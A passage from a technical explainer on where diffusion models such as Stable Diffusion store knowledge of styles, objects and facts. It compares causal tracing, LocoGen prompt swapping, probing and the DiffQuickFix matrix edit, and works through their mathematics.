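It is less clear why the same layer does not restore objects, since a clean latent contains the vase as well as the brushwork. One guess is that texture survives better than shape when only one term in the sum is clean.

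The other three layers in the table run after some text information has entered the U-Net. Three of the 16 cross-attention layers come before down-1-resnet-1. The colour layer comes just before that ResNet layer, in the same attention group as the third cross-attention layer. Six cross-attention layers come before the one in the middle block, which also receives the text directly. The activations of these three layers mix text information from the current denoising step with image content from earlier steps, and tracing cannot separate the two.

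A modified experiment could separate the effect of the clean prompt from that of the clean image. At each step of the corrupted run, one could run the U-Net once on the current latent with the clean prompt and copy the chosen layer's activation from that extra pass. The copied activation would reflect the clean prompt but not the clean image. For the first self-attention layer, this would change nothing. For down-1-resnet-1, it would show how much of the object comes from the prompt.

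### Replacing the whole caption with noise

The standard procedure corrupts only the attribute's words with noise. With "A photo of an apple in a room", the later layers still receive clean vectors for "A photo of an", and a restored layer's effect might depend on them. Basu and colleagues therefore ran a harsher test for objects, in which they restored down-1-resnet-1 and replaced the entire text embedding with Gaussian noise in all later cross-attention layers (13 of the 16, in the order data pass through the network).

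The objects still appeared in the pictures, but not when the team restored randomly chosen non-causal layers instead. Basu and colleagues describe the activations of causal layers as "signatures" of visual attributes, and write that the model can bypass the text completely if certain layers are active.

This is the best evidence that the restored activation contains the object itself, rather than only helping later layers read the caption. But "completely" is too strong. The noise did not cover the three earlier cross-attention layers, and the description does not specify which prompt they received. Their features can reach the up blocks through skip connections that branch off before the restored layer. The main text also describes adding noise to the embedding, while the appendix describes replacing it, and only replacement guarantees that none of the caption remains.

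The evidence is a selection of pictures for one layer and one attribute, without scores. It also doesn't show where the signature came from, because an activation that records a half-drawn apple would pass this test just as well as one that contains knowledge of what apples look like.

### What "distributed" means here

Basu and colleagues conclude that knowledge in the U-Net is distributed. In causal tracing, a layer passes the test only if restoring its clean activation alone is enough to bring the attribute back. Their 2024 paper describes causal layers the same way, as layers that "can independently restore" the model. Causal tracing therefore could not detect knowledge divided among layers, which the word "distributed" might suggest. If ten layers each held a tenth of the knowledge about Van Gogh, restoring any one of them would not bring the style back.

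Several layers of the U-Net can be causal without each storing its own copy of the knowledge. Because the layers run in sequence, restoring the activations at any one of them may recover an attribute only because the same information passes through them all, even if it originated elsewhere.

The U-Net and the procedure have several features that would make success common even without many stores of knowledge:

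- The clean activations already carry image content from the clean run. For the first self-attention layer this follows from the architecture, given the same starting noise. For the other layers it is very likely, but the experiments do not measure how much it contributes.
- The restoration happens at every denoising step. That is a fact about the procedure, and its effect is an inference. Each step moves the latent a little towards the clean image, and the next step starts from the improved latent, so even a weak push could add up over 50 steps. The paper has no results for restoring a layer at only some of the steps.
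- Skip connections give a restored activation more than one route to the output. After down-1-resnet-1 and the attention group that follows it, the features continue down to the middle block and also cross directly to the up block at the same resolution. Basu includes connections of this kind in the diagrams of the method, but none of the experiments cuts them to see whether the attribute still returns.

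The whole-embedding test shows that the object can return even when the later layers receive no readable text, so something other than the caption input to those layers must carry information about it forward. It is still unclear which of these three features matters most.

Basu and colleagues infer that targeted editing of the U-Net is difficult because its causal layers are spread out. That would be true if each causal layer could supply the style by itself in a normal run, since an edit would then have to change them all. But restoration alone doesn't show whether the clean model depends on any of these layers, and a few layers might still be a bottleneck between the text and the image.

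### Giving two layers a different prompt

In 2024, Basu and colleagues found such a bottleneck with a method called LocoGen, which they developed after causal tracing failed to find clearly localised knowledge in newer image generators. Each cross-attention layer receives the text separately, so LocoGen can give different layers different prompts instead of copying activations from another run.

Take the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh". LocoGen gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers another prompt, such as "a painting of a house", and leaves the original prompt in place everywhere else. It then moves this window along the network, generates an image for each position, and selects the position where the change removes the attribute most clearly. Let $c$ be the original prompt, $c'$ the other prompt, $W$ the window of layers, and $Y$ a score for how strongly the image shows the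 style. Then

$$\text{direct effect of } W = Y(c' \text{ in } W,\ c \text{ elsewhere}) - Y(c \text{ everywhere})$$

A large negative value means the image loses the style when only the layers in $W$ stop receiving the words "Van Gogh". The method fixes only the text input, so the image features at those layers still adapt as generation proceeds.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same architecture as version 1.4, a window of two layers was enough to control each attribute. The window starting at layer 6 controls objects, such as the robot R2-D2, and facts, such as who appears for "The President of the United States". The window starting at layer 8 controls style.

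These numbers count only the 16 cross-attention layers, so they don't match the tracing study's list of 70 layers, where layer 8 is a self-attention layer in the second down block. Counted in the order data pass through the network, cross-attention layers 6 to 9 are in or near the middle block, where the grid is coarse.

The team also asked people to compare images from the normal model with images from the altered one. Across the models studied, the raters confirmed a change in the attribute in 92.58% of cases, though the bar was low: any rating above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 counted. The result is good evidence that the chosen layers affect the attribute, but it doesn't mean that the style vanished in 92.58% of the images.

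Even so, the effect is larger than the U-Net's architecture would suggest. Over 50 steps, the cross-attention layers use a prompt 800 times, and 700 of those times it is still the Van Gogh prompt. Changing the prompt in only two layers is often enough to change the style, despite the 14 unchanged layers. The redundancy among cross-attention layers must therefore be limited, at least when the replacement prompt describes an ordinary painting and so has its own influence on the image.

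The small number of layers is partly built into the method. The researchers choose the size of the window, and some position always has the largest effect, so LocoGen returns a small set of layers for any attribute. Changing so few layers alters the image a lot, and that is the informative result. LocoGen also can't be used to find a role for ResNet, self-attention or feedforward layers, because it works by replacing the prompt, which those layers don't receive.

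### Why the two methods disagree

The LocoGen poster shows the two methods side by side, with "Distributed Knowledge" under causal tracing and a small set of cross-attention layers under LocoGen. These results are answers to different questions, so the second does not correct the first.

| | Causal tracing of the U-Net | LocoGen |
|---|---|---|
| Layers searched | All 70, one at a time | 16 cross-attention layers, in small windows |
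| Prompt in the rest of the model | Noise on the attribute words | Original prompt |
| Change | Copy a layer's clean output at every step | Give the window a different prompt |
| Success | The attribute returns | The attribute disappears |
| What success implies | This activation is enough to restore the attribute | The image depends on the text these layers receive |

Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose the words "Van Gogh" affect the image mainly through cross-attention layers 8 and 9. Replacing the prompt in those layers would remove the style, as in the LocoGen experiments. With the normal prompt, the two layers add brushwork to the latent during the early steps. At every later step, the whole U-Net processes a latent that contains brushwork, so copying clean activations from many layers can restore the style, as in the causal tracing experiments. Even copying them from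 the first self-attention layer, which never receives the prompt, could restore it.

This account is a reconstruction that fits the evidence, but neither paper tests it. One could test it by giving the clean prompt to layers 8 and 9 and a corrupted prompt to every other layer. If the image still showed the style, the text input to those two layers would be sufficient as well as important. If it did not, other layers must also need the name, even though changing the prompt in layers 8 and 9 alone is enough to disrupt the style.

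LocoGen finds the layers where the words have the most influence. Later layers may be mostly responsible for turning the text's signal into the swirls and thick paint of a Van Gogh. Neither experiment locates knowledge of what a Van Gogh looks like in particular weights.

### Lettering and unprompted choices

Later studies have applied prompt swapping to other kinds of content. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine the words written inside an image. They generated an image from a prompt such as "A sign that says" followed by a word, replacing the keys and values in one cross-attention layer at a time with those from a prompt containing a different word. They then used text-recognition software to check which word appeared.

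The search began with SDXL, a larger successor to the early versions of Stable Diffusion. Three of its 70 cross-attention layers, numbers 55 to 57, had the strongest effect. (The U-Net in version 1.4 also has 70 layers, but that count includes all types.) The three layers contain 0.61% of SDXL's parameters. In two other generators, DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 3, a single layer stood out.

Staniszewski and colleagues also tested whether these layers control anything besides lettering. They gave the three SDXL layers a prompt with both a different word and a different scene. Agreement between the lettering and the new word, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.206 to 0.331, while agreement with the old word fell from 0.354 to 0.203. The image's similarity to the original scene description barely changed, from 0.727 to 0.724. The layers therefore affect the word with little effect on the scene,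 which is a stronger result than a large effect on the word alone. However, the scores are low because SDXL renders text poorly, and its effects were more spread out across layers than those in the other two models.

Lettering is an unusually good candidate for localisation because the prompt gives the exact word the model has to copy. Many other image features have no counterpart in the prompt. For example, a model given the prompt "a photo of a person" still has to produce a person of some apparent age and gender.

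Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied these unprompted choices in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated images from general prompts, stored the activations, and labeled each image with a separate classifier. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from one layer's activations at one step. Probes worked better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and best around the middle block.

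A probe shows only that an activation contains information, so the team also intervened on the activations. For each probe, they took the direction in activation space that best separated groups such as men and women, and pushed the activations along it during generation. They measured success by how far the mix of people in the images was from even, where 0 is perfect balance.

| Distance from an even mix | Gender | Age | Race |
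|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Pushing after cross-attention layers | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Pushing after self-attention layers | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

For gender, if each average is treated as a single split, these distances correspond to about 90–10 in the unmodified model, 76–24 with cross-attention and 56–44 with self-attention. Both interventions used the same transformer blocks, so network depth does not explain the difference. When Zaleska and colleagues fine-tuned the selected layers instead, self-attention did better than cross-attention for gender but worse for age and race.

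They propose that the starting noise contains slight, unrelated hints, such as longer hair in one place and lipstick in another. Self-attention connects distant parts of the picture, so it could turn these hints into one consistent person. Swapping prompts in the style of LocoGen would miss this process because it can reach only cross-attention layers, and because the new prompt ("a photo of a man") specifies a gender that the original prompt left open.

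Zaleska and colleagues go further and argue that prompted and unprompted choices involve distinct mechanisms. They trained probes to tell whether an activation came from a general prompt or a specific one. The probes were right between 57% and 89% of the time on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. But different prompts put different vectors into the U-Net, so we should expect some difference in the activations even if the mechanism is the same. Another of their results suggests that the mechanisms are not distinct, since directions learned from specific prompts balanced gender as well as those learned from general prompts, with distances of 0.087 and 0.089.

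Their experiment with SDXL shows how hard it can be to classify a result as local or distributed. For the prompt "a photo of the USA president", they selected 20 of the 70 self-attention layers and tried to steer 100 images towards Barack Obama. Steering the selected layers worked in 83% of cases, compared with 91% for all 70 layers and 51% for 20 random layers. Selection clearly helps, and it damaged the images less than steering every layer. But steering random layers still worked about half the time, so the influence on which president appears extends well beyond the best 20 layers.

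### Units smaller than a layer

Each cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion contains several heads that process the text in parallel, so a layer could look unspecialised because its heads do different things. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2025) describes a visual concept with one importance score for every cross-attention head in the model, which gives a graded profile across the network instead of a single location. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues analysed the matrices that convert text vectors into image features. They found that a concept occupies a few directions in these matrices, but that those directions are spread across heads.

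Where attributes show up may also depend on the denoising step. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) removed one word at a time from a prompt, kept the starting noise fixed, and measured how each head's use of the remaining words changed. Heads showed specialised patterns that varied across the denoising steps. Basu and colleagues restored a layer at all the steps, and LocoGen's standard intervention also covers the whole generation, so neither would reveal a layer that matters only early or only late.

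How widely knowledge is spread across a model also depends on the type of content. In image generators that use transformers instead of a U-Net, *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found that some kinds of knowledge are concentrated in a few blocks, while others, such as knowledge of animals, are spread across more of them.

The apparently precise location of memorised training images proved unreliable. In 2024, Hintersdorf and colleagues traced the memorisation of individual images to neurons in cross-attention layers, as Staniszewski and colleagues recount. *Finding DoRI* (2025) challenges the assumption that such memories are local. It found that many widely separated text embeddings can trigger the same memorised image and can produce quite different activations inside the model. Different methods for finding the responsible weights also selected inconsistent sets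 for the same image. Removing the weights that one method selects can therefore stop some embeddings from triggering a memorised image while others still trigger it.

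## Why does one early text-encoder layer bring the image back?

The text encoder gave a much simpler result than the U-Net. Of its 24 layers, only self-attn-0, the first self-attention layer, passed the restoration test, and only at the last subject token. Basu and colleagues found this for all four attributes, so the same layer brings back a vase, the style of Monet, a blue car or a running dog. Restoring this layer works for most captions, but not all. The paper shows images where restoring self-attn-4 or self-attn-5 at the same token failed, and Basu's slides add examples for self-attn-7 and self-attn-8.

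Restoring a single vector is therefore enough to bring the image back. Basu and colleagues conclude that the encoder concentrates its knowledge of visual attributes in this layer. Several other explanations would also account for the result, and some don't involve where knowledge is stored.

The evidence that the layer matters is better than the evidence that the token does. In the slides' example, "Photo of a bottle in a room", only the restoration at "bottle" brings the bottle back. But three of the other four tokens come before "bottle", so the causal mask keeps the noise from reaching them. Their activations are the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring them could not have changed the image. The only informative comparison is with "room", where self-attn-0 can copy something from "bottle" but restoring its output did not bring the bottle back.

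The last subject token is always also the last corrupted token, so either fact could explain why it matters. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* separated the two for language models by also adding noise to the token after the subject, and the last subject token remained important. Basu and colleagues report no such test for CLIP.

### Following one restoration

Take "airplane in the style of Van Gogh" again, with one token each for "Van" and "Gogh". Let $e$ be the clean embedding at "Gogh", including its position embedding, and $n$ the noise. Let $o_0$ and $\tilde{o}_0$ be the outputs of self-attn-0 at "Gogh" in the clean and corrupted runs.

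1. The corrupted run starts with $e + n$ at "Gogh" and a similarly noisy vector at "Van". The other 75 positions start clean.
2. Self-attn-0 computes an output for every position. At "Gogh", it averages values from two noisy positions and six clean ones. The 69 later positions can also pick up noise from the two names.
3. The restoration replaces $\tilde{o}_0$ with $o_0$ at "Gogh", which makes the residual stream there $e + n + o_0$. In the clean run it would be $e + o_0$, so the original noise is the only error left at this position. "Van" is still noisy, and the later positions keep their corrupted outputs from self-attn-0.
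4. The next layer, mlp-0, processes the mixture at "Gogh" and adds its own output to the stream.
5. At self-attn-1, the later positions can draw on the repaired stream at "Gogh" for the first time. Ten more attention layers give them further chances.
6. After the last block, the final vectors go to the U-Net's cross-attention layers, and the style reaches the image.

Restoring $o_0$ can bring the image back because $o_0$ contains a second copy of the name. Noise ruins the first copy, in the embeddings, but the restored output at "Gogh" can include transformed versions of the original embeddings of both "Van" and "Gogh". How much each word contributes depends on the attention weights, which Basu and colleagues do not report.

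In the restored run, the style returns even though the 69 later positions never receive clean outputs from self-attn-0. So anything they normally copy from the name in the first layer is not essential, and the necessary information can reach them from "Gogh" in later layers.

### Errors build up after the first layer

A restored layer adds a clean output to a stream that already contains errors. Number the 24 layers from 0 to 23, and let $o_l$ and $\tilde{o}_l$ be the clean and corrupted outputs of layer $l$ at "Gogh". Right after the restoration of layer $k$, the stream at "Gogh" differs from its clean value by

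$$n + \sum_{l<k} (\tilde{o}_l - o_l)$$

For self-attn-0, the sum is empty and only the noise remains. For self-attn-4, which is layer 8 in this count, the stream also contains the errors of eight earlier layers. The clean output of self-attn-4 does not cancel these errors, because the model computed it from a stream without them.

Self-attn-0 is therefore the first point after the noise where a repair is possible, and a repair there leaves the fewest errors. This would be true whatever the layer had learned, even if it stored no visual knowledge and only passed the word's representation to the next layer.

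The algebra is certain, but it doesn't show how much the errors matter, since some could cancel out. It also suggests a gradual decline from one layer to the next, but the reported result is more abrupt. Mlp-0 comes right after self-attn-0 and has only one additional error term, yet it fails to bring the image back. The yes-or-no threshold may hide a gradual decline, or that one term, the error in the output of self-attn-0, may be unusually large.

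### The first output may be unusually large

The first term, $o_0$, may be large because layer normalisation rescales the embedding before self-attn-0 receives it, so a short embedding does not lead to a short output. If CLIP's word embeddings are short, self-attn-0 could add a vector many times longer than the embedding. Later layers normalise the sum before using it, so a long $o_0$ would largely determine the direction of the normalised vector, and the leftover noise would hardly matter.

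An invented example shows how much could depend on this. Suppose the embedding has length 1, the noise and the output of mlp-0 each have length 3, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. Suppose also that the corrupted output of self-attn-0 is as long as the clean one but unrelated to it. The table gives the cosine similarity between the restored and clean streams at "Gogh", right after the restored layer. A similarity of 1 means that they point the same way.

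| Length of self-attn-0's output (invented) | After restoring self-attn-0 | After restoring mlp-0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

If the first output is short, restoring mlp-0 recovers more than restoring self-attn-0. If it is long, restoring self-attn-0 recovers nearly everything and restoring mlp-0 recovers almost nothing. The second row resembles the reported result, and producing it requires no assumption about where the encoder stores knowledge.

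The example exaggerates the contrast, because six of the eight positions that feed into "Gogh" are clean in both runs, so the clean and corrupted outputs would have something in common. None of these papers tests the explanation or reports the lengths of the vectors in CLIP's encoder.

### Joining the parts of a name

Self-attn-0 is also the first layer that can combine information from "Van" and "Gogh", so it may matter because it turns two ambiguous tokens into one name.

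Research on language models provides some support. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) traced facts in GPT-J and found a strong effect in the earliest attention layers at the last subject token, which they think probably reflects the model recognising the subject's name as a unit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* had already found that early attention matters more in GPT-J (28 blocks) and GPT-NeoX (44) than in GPT-2 XL (48). That paper suggests that a model with fewer layers must join up a name within a layer or two. CLIP's text encoder has only 12 blocks, so by the same reasoning we would expect the effect to be even more concentrated there.

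However, most of the captions contain no multi-word name for the layer to join. Four of the seven styles have such names (Pablo Picasso, Salvador Dalí, Van Gogh and Leonardo da Vinci), and they account for 320 of the 1,344 captions, or 24%. The other attributes are single words, though a few may split into several tokens. In "a blue car", restoring the output of self-attn-0 at "blue" still brings back the colour, even though that output can draw only on the start-of-text token, "a" and "blue" itself.

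Joining the tokens of a name therefore can't be the general explanation, though it may partly explain the result for artists. The paper pools single-token and multi-token subjects. Comparing them would test this explanation, since joining should make self-attn-0 more important for multi-token subjects.

In long names, an earlier word can be decisive instead of the last token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* gives the examples of "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player". The same could be true of "Leonardo" in "Leonardo da Vinci".

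The causal mask also doesn't fully explain why the last subject token matters so much. Park and Jo traced facts in two language models without such a mask, where the first token of a name can use information from the last. The strongest early effects were still at the last subject token. One of the two models started from the weights of a model with a causal mask, but the other did not.

### The information moves on

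Restoring "Gogh" at later layers may fail because the end-of-text and padding positions have already copied the information they use from it.

For the last few layers, this follows almost directly from the architecture. Self-attn-11 is the last attention layer, so restoring its output at "Gogh" can change only one of the 77 vectors that the U-Net receives. A repair at self-attn-4 could still spread to other positions through the seven attention layers after it.

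That one vector probably matters little. In their work on memorised prompts, Kim and No showed that the final word vectors are not enough to produce a coherent picture. They also altered the end-of-text and padding vectors separately, and the table gives the copy-detection scores.

| Change to the encoder's output | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|
| Replace the padding with copies of the end-of-text vector | 0.85 |
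| Replace everything after the start token with the end-of-text vector | 0.49 |
| Set only the end-of-text vector to zero | 0.95 |
| Set only the padding vectors to zero | 0.07 |

The end-of-text vector alone is enough to preserve much of the picture, as the second row shows. The model can also do without it, because the padding contains near copies. Removing the padding changes the picture a lot, but the result still matches the prompt fairly well, with a CLIPScore of 0.29 compared with 0.32 when only the end-of-text vector is missing. The similarity score measures whether the model reproduces a particular image, so it can be low even when the picture shows the right subject.

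By the end of the encoder, dozens of positions after the subject's own token contain information about the subject. The bicycle example from Zhang and colleagues suggests that this also happens with prompts that weren't memorised.

This explains why the last layers fail much better than it explains why self-attn-4 does. Whether it applies to self-attn-4 depends on how early the later positions copy the name, but these studies examined only the encoder's final output. An experimenter could test this by blocking attention to "Gogh" from a chosen layer onwards. If the style stayed intact when attention was blocked from self-attn-4 onwards, the information would already have reached the later positions before that layer.

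### What the later layers add

If self-attn-0 alone produced everything the U-Net needs, the other 23 layers would contribute little. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to examine what those layers contribute. The method takes the residual stream after one of the encoder's blocks, at all positions including the padding, applies the encoder's final layer normalisation, and gives the result to the image generator as if it were the finished text embedding. Without that normalisation, the images are meaningless.

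They applied this to clean prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose CLIP encoder is larger than the one in version 1.4, and in DeepFloyd IF, whose text encoder is the language model T5. They generated images from every fourth layer, with four random seeds per prompt. Human raters and GPT-4V then answered roughly 66,560 questions about the images, such as whether a given object was present.

With T5, images of a rare animal showed first a generic animal, then a mammal, then the right species. With CLIP, the first meaningful image already looked much like the final animal, and later layers mostly refined it. This fits the idea that CLIP's encoder identifies a subject early, but it also fits the idea that the later positions copy the subject early, since the method decodes those positions too.

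Other parts of a prompt need more layers. Early representations tend to contain the right concepts without the right relations between them. For "A cake on a cloud", an image from an early layer shows a cake decorated with a cloud, a later one shows clouds as frosting, and only the final layer's image shows the cake on the cloud. Images for prompts with two coloured objects generally became correct in the last few layers. Toker and colleagues mainly describe the DeepFloyd results and mention Stable Diffusion where it differed. For example, both objects tended to appear before both colours in Stable Diffusion, while the colours often came first in DeepFloyd.

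Later layers can also make the image worse. About 80% of the simple prompts that ended in a wrong image had produced a correct one at an earlier layer.

Most of this work would not show up in the tracing study, because its captions usually name one object and one attribute, which leaves little for later layers to sort out. In "a red dog and a white cat", restoring self-attn-0 at "white" might well bring back something white, but which animal gets the colour could depend on much later layers.

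The two methods are consistent with each other. When Basu and colleagues restore self-attn-0, the other 23 layers process the repaired stream and can add whatever they normally add. When they restore mlp-11, only a final normalisation follows. A successful restoration at the first layer therefore depends on every later layer, and those layers could hold part of the knowledge about Van Gogh.

If Diffusion Lens produces a poor image from an early layer, the information could be missing, or it could be present in a form the U-Net can't use. Sampling every fourth layer also provides little evidence about the first one. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that the method decodes the whole stream rather than the contributions of individual attention or MLP layers. That paper decodes these contributions separately, but in an image encoder. Applying the same technique to CLIP's text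 encoder would show what self-attn-0 adds by itself.

### Why language models gave a different answer

Basu and colleagues present their result as the opposite of the one for language models, where the middle MLP layers were the important ones at the last subject token. Part of the difference comes from the methods used.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes two kinds of restoration in GPT-2 XL. The first replaces the entire residual stream at one token, which removes every error there. This raised the probability of the right word by an average of 8.7 percentage points at the best layer, block 15. The second replaces only MLP outputs or only attention outputs, as Basu and colleagues do with CLIP. Restoring a single such output usually had a negligible effect, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring ones together. The gain at the last subject token was 6.6 points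 for MLPs and 1.6 for attention.

Restoring several layers at once has become common practice. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) restores five neighbouring MLP layers by default, and Park and Jo also restore several because each layer contributes little.

| | GPT-2 XL | CLIP text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP layers | 96 | 24 |
| Outputs restored together | Ten of the same type | One |
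| Where the result comes from | The vector at the last token | The vectors at all 77 positions |
| Best layers at the last subject token | MLPs, centred on block 17 | Self-attn-0 |

Testing GPT-2 XL one layer at a time might have found no causal layers. Several neighbouring MLPs in CLIP might pass the test together even though each fails alone. CLIP's text encoder has only 12 blocks, so a window of two or three would cover about the same share of the network as a window of ten does in GPT-2 XL.

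Still, the difference in method can't fully explain the difference in results. Restoring several layers together makes it easier to recover the original output, but in CLIP restoring self-attn-0 alone is enough. Restoring a single output rarely has such an effect in GPT-2 XL. One reason may be that CLIP has only 24 layers, fewer than GPT-2 XL, so each has to do a larger share of the processing.

A language model predicts the next word from one position, and tracing finds a second important site at that position, in the upper layers. CLIP's encoder outputs its result at many positions (third row of the table). Restoring one position at a time could easily miss an equivalent site in CLIP, because the information is spread over the end-of-text and padding vectors.

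Early attention also had strong effects in GPT-J, where Meng and colleagues tested the cause. They restored the whole stream at one layer while holding all attention outputs at the last subject token at their corrupted values, and the effects barely changed. When they held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values instead, the effects of early layers fell sharply. They concluded that MLPs in blocks 3 to 8 recall the facts and that attention at this token is not decisive. So restoring early attention can have a large effect even in a model where MLPs recall the facts.

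Basu and colleagues did not run this test on CLIP. It would involve restoring self-attn-0 at "Gogh" while keeping the MLP outputs there corrupted. If the style failed to return, self-attn-0 would be supplying the name, and the MLPs would be needed to turn it into something the U-Net can use. If the style returned, the case that self-attn-0 stores the knowledge would be much stronger, because the MLPs at that token could not have supplied it.

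### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful next step would be to restore the whole residual stream at the last subject token, after each layer in turn. If restoring later layers fails because errors build up, this should bring the image back even at layers well past the first block, since it removes all the errors at that position. If restoring later layers fails because the information has already moved to other tokens, even a perfect repair at "Gogh" would not bring the image back.

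The same experiment would test whether self-attn-0 matters because it joins the parts of a name. Restoring the stream at "Gogh" before self-attn-0 gives the encoder a clean "Gogh" but leaves "Van" noisy. Restoring it after the layer also brings in whatever the layer copied from a clean "Van". If the image improved much more with the second restoration, that would mean joining matters. Single-token subjects can't show this difference, because restoring their embedding before the layer already removes all the noise and reproduces the clean image.

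Replacing Van Gogh's name in the prompt with another painter's, instead of adding noise, would test whether the noise explains the result. If restoring self-attn-4 then brought back Van Gogh's style, the noise would have caused its earlier failure. If self-attn-0 were still the only layer that worked when restored, the noise would be an unlikely explanation, but the information moving on or the size of the first output could still be the reason.

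The size explanation takes the least compute to test because it doesn't require generating images. The test involves running the text encoder on the captions and comparing the length of self-attn-0's output with the lengths of the embedding, the noise and the other layers' outputs. If self-attn-0's output were not longer than the others, this explanation would be much less plausible.

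## How can changing one matrix remove a style or update a fact?

Restoring the output of self-attn-0 at "Gogh" brings back the style of Van Gogh, so replacing that output with one for an ordinary painting might take the style away. Basu and colleagues built an editing method, DiffQuickFix, on this idea. It changes one matrix in the text encoder so that every prompt naming Van Gogh should produce a picture in some other style. It can also update a fact, such as who appears for "the President of the United States". The method needs only pairs of old and new phrases, without images or gradient training.

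### Why the output matrix?

DiffQuickFix changes only $W_{out}$, the last of the four learned matrices in self-attn-0. This matrix turns the weighted average of values into the layer's output.

Basu and colleagues don't compare the four matrices, but $W_{out}$ is a practical one to edit because it produces the vector they restored in the tracing experiments, so an edit to it acts exactly where tracing found an effect. The layer's output is also a linear function of $W_{out}$, so finding the best new matrix is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. The query and key matrices, $W_q$ and $W_k$, act through the softmax, so changing them would require an iterative search.

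$W_{out}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, so it has 589,824 weights. Its input joins the outputs of twelve attention heads, with 64 numbers each, and its output is a vector of the encoder's width. According to CompVis, the text encoder has 123 million parameters, so the edit changes about 0.48% of the encoder, or 0.06% of the encoder and U-Net together.

### Keys and values

Two vectors define an edit. Researchers who edit models call them the key and the value, but they are different from the keys and values inside the attention layer. Here is how the method works with the phrases "Van Gogh" and "painting".

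1. Run "Van Gogh" through the encoder as far as self-attn-0, and take the weighted average at "Gogh" before $W_{out}$ multiplies it. This is the key, $k$.
2. Do the same for "painting", then multiply the result by the original $W_{out}$. This is the value, $v$, which is what the unedited layer adds to the stream for an ordinary painting.
3. Find a new matrix that converts $k$ into something close to $v$ but differs little from the original matrix.
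4. Put the new matrix into the encoder.

The edit leaves the word embedding of "Gogh" in the residual stream. Later layers receive the sum of this embedding and the new output, so the style can disappear only if those layers depend mainly on the new output.

The new matrix applies at all 77 positions. In the first layer, the end-of-text token can attend to "Gogh" directly, and its average then includes some information about the name. The edited matrix also changes that part of the average, to the extent that the part aligns with $k$.

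To update a fact, DiffQuickFix redirects a title such as "President of the United States" to the meaning of the name of the person who holds it. The value comes from the original encoder's output for that name, so the U-Net must already be able to draw the person's face. The method cannot add a person who was not in the model's training data.

### Solving for the new matrix

Let $W'$ be the original output matrix and $W$ the new one. For $N$ pairs of keys and values, DiffQuickFix minimises

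$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W'\|^2$$

The first term is the error on the pairs. The second adds up the squared changes to all the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily those changes count. Without the second term, infinitely many matrices would fit a single pair perfectly, including some that ruin the output for every other prompt.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero. Dividing by 2 gives

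$$\sum_i (W k_i - v_i)k_i^T + \lambda(W - W') = 0$$

Moving everything that contains $W$ to the left gives

$$W\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big) = \lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists whenever $\lambda$ is positive, because the eigenvalues of the sum of the $k_i k_i^T$ are never negative and adding $\lambda I$ makes them all positive.

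Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) had already derived this formula in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* for TIME, a method that edits $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the U-Net's 16 cross-attention layers. TIME changes 2.2% of the U-Net's parameters, about 19 million weights, in around 0.4 seconds. DiffQuickFix applies the same formula to a matrix in the CLIP text encoder with about a thirtieth as many weights.

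With only one pair, the solution simplifies. The edited matrix converts any vector $x$ into

$$W x = W' x + \frac{k \cdot x}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}\,(v - W'k)$$

The bracket on the right is the difference between the new and old outputs for the key. The edit shifts outputs only along this direction, and the fraction determines how far. The fraction depends on the overlap $k \cdot x$, so the outputs for vectors at right angles to the key don't change.

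### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the original matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, the key is (1, 0), and the value is (0, 1). The table shows the edited matrix's output for three vectors.

| Vector | Overlap with the key | Result with λ = 1 | Result with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the key | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.05, 1.35) |

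With $\lambda = 1$, the key moves halfway to its target, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it moves 91% of the way. The vector (0, 1) does not move in either case.

The third vector, (0.6, 0.8), was not part of the edit, but its output moves 60% as far as the key's because the two vectors overlap. If the key stood for Van Gogh's style and the third vector for Monet's, removing Van Gogh's style would also distort Monet's, and a stronger edit would distort it more.

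The overlap also makes the edit useful. In "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the average at "Gogh" differs from the average for the bare phrase "Van Gogh", because it draws on more words and the name is in a different position. The edit affects this prompt only because the two averages overlap. Orgad and colleagues saw both effects when they used TIME to reduce gender stereotypes. Editing the model to show more women as software developers also made it show more women as CEOs.

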